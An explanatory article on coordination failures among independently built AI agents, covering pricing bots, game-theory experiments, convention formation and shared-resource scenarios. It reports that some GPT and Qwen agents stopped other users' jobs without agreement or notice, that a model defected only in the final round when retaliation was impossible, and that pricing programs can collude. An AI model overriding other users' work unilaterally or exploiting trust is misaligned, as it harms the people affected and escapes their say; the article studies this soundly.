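# Coordination failures among independently built AI systems, and whether markets, voting or other mechanisms prevent them

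## What counts as a coordination failure between AI systems

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than another outcome they could have reached together. Economists have long studied such failures among people and firms. The same failures can happen among AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and take actions, usually for a user or an organisation. These failures are most worrying when the agents are independently built, meaning that different developers made them without agreeing in advance how they would behave together. For example, one company's purchasing agent may haggle with another company's sales agent, or two coding agents may edit the same files for different employers. Most proposed remedies are mechanisms, such as auctions and votes. A mechanism is a set of rules that sets what messages agents may send, what actions they may take, and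 how these determine the outcome.

An early and unusually well documented case involved two programs far simpler than any current agent. In 2011 a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's Berkeley laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, and the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes working out the pattern by watching the listing. Once a day a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a rival named bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

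One full round therefore multiplies each price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. Any product above 1 makes the prices grow every round, and at 26.8% a round they double roughly every three days. The recorded prices fit this calculation closely. If profnath's copy was priced at $1,730,045.91, bordeebook's was priced at about $2.198 million. Ten more rounds would bring bordeebook's price to within $40 of the $23,698,655.93 peak that Eisen saw on April 18.

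Each rule made sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to sell it for slightly less than anyone else. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to cover buying the book elsewhere. The rules failed only in combination. Bordeebook's markup would have been harmless against a rival that undercut it by more than about 21%, because the product of the two multipliers would then have been below 1, so nobody could have identified the problem from bordeebook's rule alone. Victor Rosenman, whose company sells pricing software to Amazon merchants, told CNN that a price ceiling would have stopped the climb (*A Flash Crash On Amazon?*, 2011). It would have, but both prices would then have stayed near the ceiling, and the two rules would still have been incompatible. On April 19 profnath's price dropped to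 $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. When CNN looked some days later, the new book cost $976.98, and Eisen thought the price was climbing again.

### Games, conventions and the stag hunt

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each gets from every combination of choices. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. A coordination game has several equilibria, and the players do well only if their choices fit together. In the usual example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and either works.

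A convention is one of several equally workable ways of acting, and it helps only if everyone follows the same one. To rely on it, agents need something close to common knowledge: each knows the convention, knows that the others know it, and so on. An agent that has read a style guide lacks this knowledge if it cannot tell whether its partner has read the guide or expects anyone to follow it. Without a convention, agents may still find a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that stands out without any agreement. Two coding agents that must save their work to the same folder, and can choose among "output", "x7" and "tmp2", will probably both choose "output". This works only if the same option stands out to both.

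Driving has no better and worse equilibrium. The stag hunt does. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In this version the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, since a hunter who switched alone would drop from 4 to 3 in the first case and from 2 to 0 in the second. Now suppose A thinks that B will hunt stag with probability *p*. A expects 4*p* from hunting stag and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from hunting hare, so stag is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. At 60% confidence, A expects 2.4 from stag and 2.6 from hare, and so hunts hare. If B has the same doubts, both end up with 2 when they could have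 had 4, even though neither has miscalculated. This can happen even if A is certain that B would prefer the stag, because A may doubt that B trusts A to turn up.

In a larger group, A needs more confidence in each of the other hunters. Suppose the stag needs four hunters and the payoffs stay the same, with "B" now standing for all three others. If those three decide independently, A must expect each of them to join with a probability of about 87% (the cube root of two-thirds).

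John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the equilibrium with the better payoffs payoff-dominant and the safer one risk-dominant. In a symmetric two-by-two game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to make either choice. Later theorists found conditions that favour it, such as small persistent shocks, which can move a population of learning players to the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of language-model agents whose shared information has been corrupted, reviews this theory but cautions that it does not establish that such agents form and revise beliefs as it describes.

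AI systems can end up in the worse equilibrium. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four models from four developers (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) played a four-player stag hunt. The cooperation rate was 0% without communication and 96.7% when each agent could first send a single word. This was a pilot study with models that are now old, and results so close to 0% and 100% may depend heavily on the particular set-up, although Madmoun and Lahlou report the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. It is also a little surprising that one word was enough, because in the table above even a hunter who plans to take the hare gains if its partner goes for the stag (3 instead of 2), so saying "stag" doesn't prove that the sender will hunt it.

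### Four sources of failure

Agents can fail to coordinate because they lack a shared convention, because each has information the others need, because they compete for something scarce, or because their aims conflict and they cannot make enforceable promises. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

Some coordination failures occur only because the agents lack a shared convention. Their interests do not conflict, and any workable convention would do, so a mechanism only has to pick one and make it common knowledge. A published standard, a message or a leader can each do this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives an example from driving. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an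 Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate model described traffic scenes to both. The fine-tuned models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning. The test shows that two models can block an emergency vehicle even when each faithfully follows a sound rule, but it cannot show how often such conflicts arise by accident, because the researchers trained the conflict in.

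Private information, something relevant that one agent knows and the others do not, makes coordination harder even among agents that want the same thing. In the experiments of *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), two agents each received a copy of a maze with about half the cells hidden and had to agree on a route by talking. Neither had any reason to conceal anything, but among the 32 models tested, those that were very good at solving mazes alone did reliably worse when they worked with an identical copy of themselves. Coordination is harder still when interests differ. The seller of a used car knows its condition, but the buyer cannot simply trust the seller's description, so a sale that would have benefited both may fall through. A mechanism for this problem has to combine the agents' information and, where their interests differ, give them a reason to report it honestly.

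Scarcity is a different problem, because communication does not create more of the resource. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. If every assistant did this, the restaurants would be fully booked but half empty. A mechanism must allocate the scarce resource, preferably to those to whom it matters most, and must penalise or prevent over-claiming.

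The standard model of conflicting aims is the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on a version in which two cooperating players get 3 points each, two defecting players get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the partner does, so when the game is played once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the stag hunt, a hunter who believes the partner's promise does best by keeping its own, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma gains most from breaking a promise when the partner trusts it. In games of ten rounds, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated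 56.9% of the time in the last round. A mechanism that has to work for both kinds of agent must change the payoffs, through penalties, deposits or contracts that someone enforces.

Messages alone may do harm in such a setting. Madmoun and Lahlou also had agents pay into a common fund, which was then multiplied, and let them punish each other afterwards. With a multiplier of 1.6, communication raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5, because other agents exploited and punished those that announced good intentions. With a multiplier of 4.0, communication raised both contributions, from 55% to 100%, and the average payoff, from 457.9 to 480.0. The usual rules of this game explain much of the contrast. If four players share the fund equally, each token paid in returns 0.4 of a token to the payer at the lower multiplier and a whole token at the higher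 one. At the higher multiplier, then, the payer loses nothing by contributing, and hardly any dilemma remains.

Real cases mix these sources. The two booksellers had incompatible pricing rules, neither knew the other's rule, and they were after the same buyer.

Hammond and colleagues instead classify failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective. Conflict is failure among agents whose objectives differ but are not completely opposed. It includes any outcome that could be improved for one agent without hurting another, which is broader than an outcome worse for all. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as pricing programs that keep prices high at customers' expense. A missing convention mostly produces miscoordination, while scarcity and conflicting aims mostly produce conflict.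 Private information can produce either, so the survey lists it as one of seven "risk factors" rather than as a type of failure. The stag hunt does not fit the scheme neatly. Its players agree on the best outcome but not on the ranking of the others, so under the strict definition it is not a common-interest game. Collusion is not a coordination failure as the term is used here, because the colluding agents succeed in coordinating. The survey mentions the Amazon book in a footnote to its discussion of collusion, but the case has little in common with collusion beyond high prices, since neither seller could hope to gain from a price that no one would pay.

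Hammond and colleagues think that miscoordination will tend to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but that greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. Some evidence contradicts their view of miscoordination, at least where agents cannot talk beforehand. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that neither a more capable model nor more reasoning effort reliably improved coordination in games built to isolate it.

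### Degrees of independence

Experiments on AI coordination differ in how separate the agents are, and many use only one model. Plain copies of a model have the same training and instructions, and differ only in their role, what they observe, and the randomness in how a language model picks words. When one model serves different users, each instance also has its own instructions, private information and a different user's interests to serve. Agents from different developers also differ in their training, and often in the software around the model. Researchers call a test with copies self-play and a test with separately produced agents cross-play.

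Some cases fall in between. The two models in the driving experiment came from one base model and differed only in their fine-tuning. Hayler and colleagues asked models to write programs that play both sides of a game, then paired one side of a program with the other side of another program that the same model had written separately. These pairs scored well below a single program playing both sides. So two programs may fail to coordinate even when the same model wrote both.

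Copies of a model may coordinate through habits that independently built systems don't share. When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced their four different models with two pairs, each from one model family, cooperation without messages in the stag hunt rose from 0% to 52.2%. An experimenter who had tested only such pairs would have thought the game moderately difficult. But a common origin doesn't guarantee coordination. In a signalling game that Hayler and colleagues call Cat and Dog, an agent can either send an arbitrary signal or give up some of its payoff to make a safe move that needs no convention. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made the safe move in about 75% of cases. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it did so in about 5%, apparently relying on a shared understanding that the copies did not have.

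Agents sometimes fail to coordinate because they are identical. Two identical agents that meet in a narrow passage may both give way and then both advance, where two different agents would have got past each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, being identical may help. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a close enough copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably choose as it does. Whether or not they are right, their argument applies only to close copies, so cooperation based on it would not continue if the copy were replaced by a dissimilar agent.

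Dispositions also vary by developer, though not in every kind of game. Affonso had models play each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies. Scores in coordination games were fairly close, from 0.62 to 0.85. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer's identity explained more of this variation than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. Two copies of a cooperative model can therefore do very well together in a prisoner's dilemma, but one of them can do badly against a model that always defects. A result for one developer's model also may not hold for its successor. The cooperation rate of Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, although that comparison mixes size with generation, and the larger GPT-5.4 had a rate of 48.4%.

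Tests on one model serving different users fall between these cases. The instances may share conventions, so their success can overstate how well agents from different developers would coordinate. But these tests do include private information and, unlike experiments in which copies all pursue a single goal, divided loyalties. Agents from different developers may still make the same mistakes if they are built on the same model, and Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar underlying models.

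## Agents from different developers without a shared convention

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting agents to work together the first time they meet, when they have not trained together or had a chance to agree on anything. In its standard form, all the agents share one score, so none has a reason to deceive or exploit the others. Their developers may agree beforehand on a general method for building agents, but not on how to handle a particular task.

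Researchers measure the problem by comparing self-play with cross-play. If J(*a*, *b*) is the average score when agent *a* takes the first role and agent *b* the second, then the self-play score of *a* is J(*a*, *a*). The cross-play score of *a* and *b* is ½[J(*a*, *b*) + J(*b*, *a*)], the average over the two role assignments. If both agents score 10 in self-play and 0 in cross-play, each can do the task, but they have settled on incompatible ways of doing it. If they score 0 in both, they may be bad at the task.

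### The Cat and Dog game

Hayler and colleagues borrowed the game Cat and Dog from earlier work on trained game-playing agents because it contains little besides the coordination problem. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, chosen at random, on her side of a wall. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without losing points. She can give up 5 points to remove the wall and let Bob see the animal. Or she can end the game and gain 1 point. Otherwise, Bob either guesses the animal, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and gains 0.5 points. Both players receive the same total.

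If Alice removes the wall, Bob is always right, and the pair gets −5 + 10 = 5. Alice could use the light to give Bob the same information without losing points, and two players who both took "on" to mean cat would always get 10. But "on means dog" would work equally well, and the rules give no reason to prefer either convention. Suppose Alice uses one of them and Bob shares it with probability *q*. Bob is always right if they match and always wrong if they don't, so the expected score is 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10. This is more than the 5 points from removing the wall only if *q* is above 75%. If each player picks a convention by tossing a coin, *q* is 50% and the average score is 0, which is worse than ending the game at once.

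Bob needs less confidence than Alice because he can no longer have the wall removed by the time he sees the light. At that point, guessing beats his 0.5 points whenever *q* is above 52.5%. If *q* is 60%, Bob is right to guess even though Alice was wrong to signal.

The agents were told in their prompts that cross-play would decide the score and that they should aim for it, but many still signalled. In one failed game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either reading and considered removing the wall, but then chose "on means cat" because an action usually goes with the first option on a list. GPT-5.2 called the opposite reading the natural one, reasoning that a light is an active warning, and guessed dog without considering declining. Gemini 3 Pro used the same convention every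 time, so it coordinated well with itself, and a developer who had tested it only in self-play would not have seen the problem.

Some models did not even signal usefully. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Even a partner who knew they did this could only guess at random or decline.

In a later run with four models from four developers (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2), the twelve pairings of different models averaged about 2.9 points, still below the guaranteed 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 as Alice in every game, which is what it would score by always removing the wall. It could not guarantee that score as Bob, and its averages with the other three models ranged from 2 to 4. Each pairing played only five games, so the individual averages are very noisy.

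More capable models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, which are small by current standards, removed the wall almost every time as Alice and declined to guess as Bob when they saw only a signal. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, did much worse than Qwen3-14B.

The effect of reasoning effort, the amount of text a model may write to itself before acting, also varied by model. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to assume a convention that did not exist. Three newer models improved with effort. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in none of its games at low effort and in 74% at high effort. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 49%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 6% to 11%, far below the roughly 75% of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Presumably, extra reasoning can hurt by producing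 a more persuasive case for one reading of the light, or help by raising the possibility that the partner could find an equally persuasive case for the other.

### Agents that write programs

Some agents write a program in advance instead of choosing each move as it comes. This is common in robotics, and it makes conventions more rigid because a program can adapt to its partner only in ways its writer foresaw. Hayler and colleagues had five models from five developers write programs for nine tasks. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The table gives average scores, which are comparable only within a row.

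| Task | What the two players must do | One program on both sides | Programs by different developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Choose between an ambiguous signal and a safe move | 9.8 | −0.5 |
| Ad-hoc conventions | Settle on a signal during ten rounds of a similar game | 96.3 | 25.5 |
| Ad-hoc conventions, permuted signals | The same, but the sender can't see which signal its button produces | 73.4 | 51.2 |
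| Tiny Hanabi | Reveal a card through a first move, with one best convention | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, with two equally good conventions | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | −184.6 | −146.9 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel that has room for only one in the middle | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column that pay off together | 1.0 | 0.9 |
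| Permuted Levers | Pick the same lever over ten rounds without shared labels | 4.6 | 5.5 |

Programs lost the most points in the ad-hoc game. A pair that made the safe move in all ten rounds would have scored 50, but programs by different models averaged about half that. In Brittle Bridge, DeepSeek's and Claude's programs often collapsed the bridge even when one program controlled both players, so the low cross-play score there partly reflects incompetence, not only failed coordination. The problem in Narrow Tunnel also occurs on real roads. A video from 2024 shows two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to yield to the other.

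Many programs relied on the order of names. This worked very well in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the models independently paired the first card with the first action and the second card with the last, and so scored more than the 8 points available from the safe move. In the original Tiny Hanabi, only the reverse pairing earns full marks, and some programs followed the names while others followed the payoffs. In Cat and Dog, some programs listed cat before dog and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. Alphabetical order would not always work either, because an agent reading the rules in German would put *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat).

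Agents that chose each move during play also had trouble coordinating, even with copies of themselves. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in all nine tasks except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers.

### Games in which agents coordinate better

Names and descriptions can also help models from different developers coordinate. In the Hint–Guess game, one player shows a card from her own hand to indicate a card in the other player's hand. If she holds a matching card, she shows it. If nothing matches, she may show the odd one out and rely on the guesser to work by elimination. Hayler and colleagues paired four models from four developers. The pairs won every game in three of the four kinds of situation and 92% of games in the hardest, while people average about 75% in this game. The models probably share these inferences because they all learned from human language, which doesn't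 indicate which animal a light bulb stands for.

Results from Hanabi are also less gloomy than those from Cat and Dog. In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited number of hints to tell each other what they hold. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) put one copy of xAI's Grok 3 Mini into teams that otherwise consisted of OpenAI's o4-mini. In self-play, Grok averaged 14.9 points out of 25 and o4-mini 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, with a reported gain of about 1.7 points over o4-mini alone, although Grok took only a fifth of the turns. If the score were an average of the two models' self-play scores, weighted by turns, the gain would be about 0.7 points, a fifth of the 3.6-point difference. Mixing models from different developers therefore does not seem to have lowered the score. Ramesh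 and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it comes from a single pair of models.

Unfamiliar partners may find it easier to coordinate in Hanabi because its hints have literal meanings. "These two cards are red" is useful even if the players share no convention about why someone would say it. The full game also allows some mistakes, and the study counted the points a team had earned before it lost its last life. Hayler and colleagues used a smaller version in which the first wrong card ends the game with a score of zero, and models from different developers did poorly in it. In a typical failure, the player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card was safe to play, which is a convention among experienced players, but the player giving the hint was not following that convention.

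Copies of the same model can coordinate in a single round without messages when the payoffs suggest an answer. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of thirteen models that its counterparts ran the same model, and scored the outcomes so that 0 matched the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 the best joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged between 0.77 and 1.00 in two-player games, depending on the number of actions, and GPT-5.6 Luna also beat that equilibrium in nearly all of them. Some of the eleven small open-weight models did well in games that reward identical choices, such as the stag hunt, where Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9. But in games that reward different choices, several Gemma models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome, presumably because the copies tended to choose alike.

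Larger groups did worse. When the copies formed two teams of two or three and had three actions to choose from, nearly all the open-weight models fell below the equilibrium in most games. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two stronger models out of the team games because of cost, so frontier models might do better. Since every game used copies, the scores are weak evidence about agents from different developers.

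### Conventions that form through repeated play

Agents that interact often enough can develop a convention without any of them proposing one. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports a naming game played by groups of 24 copies of one model. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining points for a match and losing points otherwise. Each agent had a memory of its last five encounters but no information that it belonged to a group. When the agents were all Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or all one of two Llama 3 models, the whole group was using one letter within about 15 rounds; Llama 2 groups took longer. Groups of 200 also converged.

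Chance only partly determined which letter won. Some letters won more often than others even when single agents showed no preference for them at the start. Agents nearly always repeated a choice that had just succeeded and switched after one that had failed, but as their histories grew longer and more mixed, their reactions began to favour one letter. Testing the agents one at a time would have missed this bias. When Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, the whole group switched once there were enough of them. Fewer were needed to overturn a convention that the group had been less likely to adopt in the first place.

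It is unclear how well this carries over to agents from different developers, because each group contained only one model. Different models favoured different letters, so a mixed group might take longer to settle on one, although any letter would do. The programs in the ad-hoc game had ten rounds to find a common signal, but pairs written by different developers' models still earned less than the safe move would have in about 39% of games. Repeated play is therefore not enough if the agents cannot adapt to what they observe.

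Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) try to teach that skill in *ConventionPlay*. They begin with many game-playing agents that each know only one convention. They measure how well every pair plays together and group agents with similar patterns of success, treating each group as a convention. They then train a second set of agents, each able to follow some but not all of the conventions, and finally train an agent to work with these varied partners. The final agent has to find out what its partner can do and steer it towards the best convention that both can follow. In tests with partners that knew several conventions, they report better results than earlier methods. However, the agents are not language models, and probing a partner takes time, while in Cat and Dog the first wrong guess ends the game.

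### Rules agreed in advance

If agents meet only once, their developers have to prepare them to coordinate beforehand. The best-known proposal from research on trained agents is Other-Play, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020. Suppose two players score only if they choose the same door out of five, where four identical doors are worth 10 points and the fifth is worth 9. Players trained together will settle on one of the four, but players from different pairs will probably have settled on different ones. Other-Play shuffles the identical doors separately for each player during training, so a habit of choosing a particular one no longer helps. Players who choose among the four at random match a quarter of the time, for an average of 2.5 points, so both learn to choose the fifth door and score 9 every time.

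Such an agreement is useful only if it still works when different people implement it. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied the network design and other technical details of Other-Play in a cooperative game called Yokai. Across eleven versions, agents scored an average of 4.85 when paired with agents from another version and 4.89 when paired with separately trained agents from their own, a difference well within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions and kept only the 11 of 22 that performed adequately in self-play. Separate companies might misread the specification in ways that no list of technical variations would include.

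For language models, Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short text that developers agree to put into their agents' prompts. Their hand-written version tells an agent to reject any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. The agent can check whether a different but equivalent signal could replace the one in use, and whether two similar players could swap roles. Using the light fails the first check, so Alice should remove the wall.

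With this text in the prompt, every pairing of the four models in the later Cat and Dog run scored exactly 5. The researchers also gave the models examples of good coordination from other games. Pairs from different developers then averaged about 4.8, but one pair still averaged −1. Among programs written by different developers' models, the definition raised the Cat and Dog score from −0.5 to 4.5.

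The definition lowers scores wherever a convention would have worked. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the programs had done well by relying on the order of names, the cross-play score fell from 9.5 to 7.1. The loss was larger in the ad-hoc game. Without the definition, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast choosing each move averaged 95.8 points over the ten rounds and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both scored exactly 50, because they made the safe move every time and never built up a signal. Hayler and colleagues consider this excessive caution better than relying on conventions that may not exist. That is reasonable for a single meeting with a stranger, where a misread signal scores 15 points less than the safe move. It is hard to defend for Grok's copies in the ad-hoc game, because they failed only 4% of the time without the definition.

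An automated search produced a shorter definition, under which agents should prefer actions that fit several interpretations the partner might have. It did better than the hand-written one in self-play with Grok 4.1 Fast and led to modest gains when programs written by different developers' models were paired. Neither version improved scores in the small Hanabi game.

A rule against arbitrary choices also cannot help when the agents have to make one. In Brittle Bridge, the hand-written definition raised the failure rate of Grok's copies from 14% to 30%, as each waited for the other to step onto the bridge. The agents needed a rule for who goes first, and almost any such rule would have worked.

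Aviation has had such a rule for decades. Airliners carry collision-avoidance units, known as TCAS, which track nearby aircraft and tell the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Several manufacturers build these units to a common standard. When one unit chooses a direction, it sends the other a message ruling out that direction, and the other chooses the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a unique number assigned to each aircraft, reverses its choice. This works even though the address is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to climb, because both units can read the addresses, the two addresses always differ, and every manufacturer applies the same rule to them.

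The standard can fail when one crew doesn't follow it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew descended as its collision-avoidance unit instructed. The other crew's unit called for a climb, but the crew obeyed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend.

AI agents have standards for exchanging messages but no comparable standard for breaking ties. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, standardises how AI applications connect to tools and data sources. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, covers communication between agents. An agent publishes a description of its skills and how to reach it, and other agents send it tasks. The protocol also defines labels for a task's progress, such as "working" or "completed". Two companies' agents can therefore exchange requests without custom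 software for each pair.

A channel like this would make Cat and Dog trivial, since Alice could tell Bob which animal she sees. It helps less when two agents meet at a narrow passage, because both may say they will wait and then both say they will go. MCP and A2A do not specify which of two conflicting edits to a file should stand, or which agent should give way when their combined plans would exceed a shared budget. Developers could add such rules on top of the protocols, for example by letting the agent with the lower identifier go first, but both sides would have to adopt the same rule before their agents met.

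## Agents sharing a resource for different users, with and without a leader

When agents have no rule for who gives way, one agent can decide for all of them. A coordinator is a single agent that receives every user's request and acts for everyone. A team lead is an extra agent that directs or advises the others, while each user keeps a separate agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared both arrangements with leaderless teams.

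The study uses 77 scenarios in four environments. In the first, researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. In the second, called the merge queue, four programmers want their changes in a software release but share one or two machines for the required tests. In the third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic. In the fourth, personal assistants arrange a joint food order, restaurant reservation or trip. Each scenario ran with a coordinator, with a team whose agents could message each other, and with a silent team whose agents could not. The 74 scenarios in the other three environments, excluding the merge queue, form a benchmark named MAMUBench.

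The models were Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, though only the Claude models were tested in all four environments. No reported team mixed models, so the agents differed by user, instructions and information, but not by developer. The table gives the Claude models' scores as percentages of the best possible result, and "team" refers to the team that could exchange messages.

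| Shared resource | What the score measures | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of the finished jobs | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | Value of the changes released | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |
| Group orders and bookings | One user's particular request honoured | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

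The other three models also did worse in teams than as coordinators wherever the researchers tested them. The Claude models ran without extended reasoning in both roles, so their scores may understate what they can do.

### When no agent sets priorities

In one token-budget scenario, four researchers' jobs need a total of 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs 40 tests (72 million) as evidence for an executive review on Monday. Viktor wants ten experiments for a paper (54 million), though the later ones add less. Omar could run fewer of his 40 routine checks (72 million), and Rosa's two-stage job (90 million) can wait until Friday. One sensible plan would run all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments, for 99 million tokens, and cancel everything else.

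The jobs start automatically and take about 15 hours. If nobody cancels any, together they use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget runs out after just over five hours with little or nothing finished. This is bad even for Omar and Rosa, who gain nothing from half-finished work. Silent teams came close to this outcome across the 25 budget scenarios, where Opus 5 teams achieved 7% of the best possible value and Sonnet 5 teams achieved 2%.

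Messages helped, but the larger teams still did badly because few of their agents acted. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents tried to change a job at some point, compared with only 10% and 25% in teams of sixteen. A single agent could have made all the cuts, since the rules let any agent cancel any job, but it had to make the right ones early enough. Across runs, the lower scores of larger teams were associated with low participation, late starts and, above all, tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

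GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without agreement or notice 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because some work had to be cut. It is still a poor way to decide what to cut, since the affected users had no say. In a team of agents from several developers, users whose agents never interfere might regularly lose out to users whose agents do. These runs used single-model teams, so they could not show whether this happens.

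The merge queue had a similar problem. In the hardest scenario, four changes needed 130 minutes on a single test machine, but the release closed after 105. One change fixed a security flaw that the company was about to announce, and another mainly improved examples in the documentation. The agents knew that not everything would fit and that they should release the most valuable set. Yet across the three merge-queue scenarios, they merged the more valuable change first in only 19–49% of the pairs of changes they merged, compared with 97–100% for the coordinator.

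### Team leads and priority orders

Paliskara and colleagues tried two kinds of lead on the token budget. One had sole control of the jobs. The other could only advise, but users instructed their agents to follow its decisions. Both raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

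The leads and the coordinator had different instructions, so these results don't show that a lead is better than a coordinator. Every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good per token, ignore equal shares and commit to a plan within fifteen minutes. The coordinator's brief ended with "Do your best for everyone." Service errors also removed many of the Sonnet 5 runs, including 121 of the 200 four-user runs in which the lead controlled the jobs and ranked them by value.

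Leads had more mixed effects in the merge queue. The next table covers the scenario with one test machine, where a fictional release manager set the priority order.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team without a lead | 65% | 55% |
| Team and lead, without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team with a written charter, no lead | 81% | 58% |
| Team given the priority order, no lead | 97% | 67% |
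| Team given the order and told to drop the last change, no lead | 83% | 95% |
| Team and lead given the order | 45% | 67% |
| Team and lead given the order, with the lead dropping the last change at once | 95% | 96% |

A lead without guidance lowered both models' scores. Opus 5 scored nearly perfectly with the priority order alone, and adding a lead more than halved its score. However, the four rows that involve the order are based on only four or five runs each, and in the two easier scenarios, teams with the same lead scored 84% and 100%. The lead may have lowered scores by causing delay. Each check took between 12 and 45 minutes, so the team did not have time to wait long for a decision or test a change that would not make the release.

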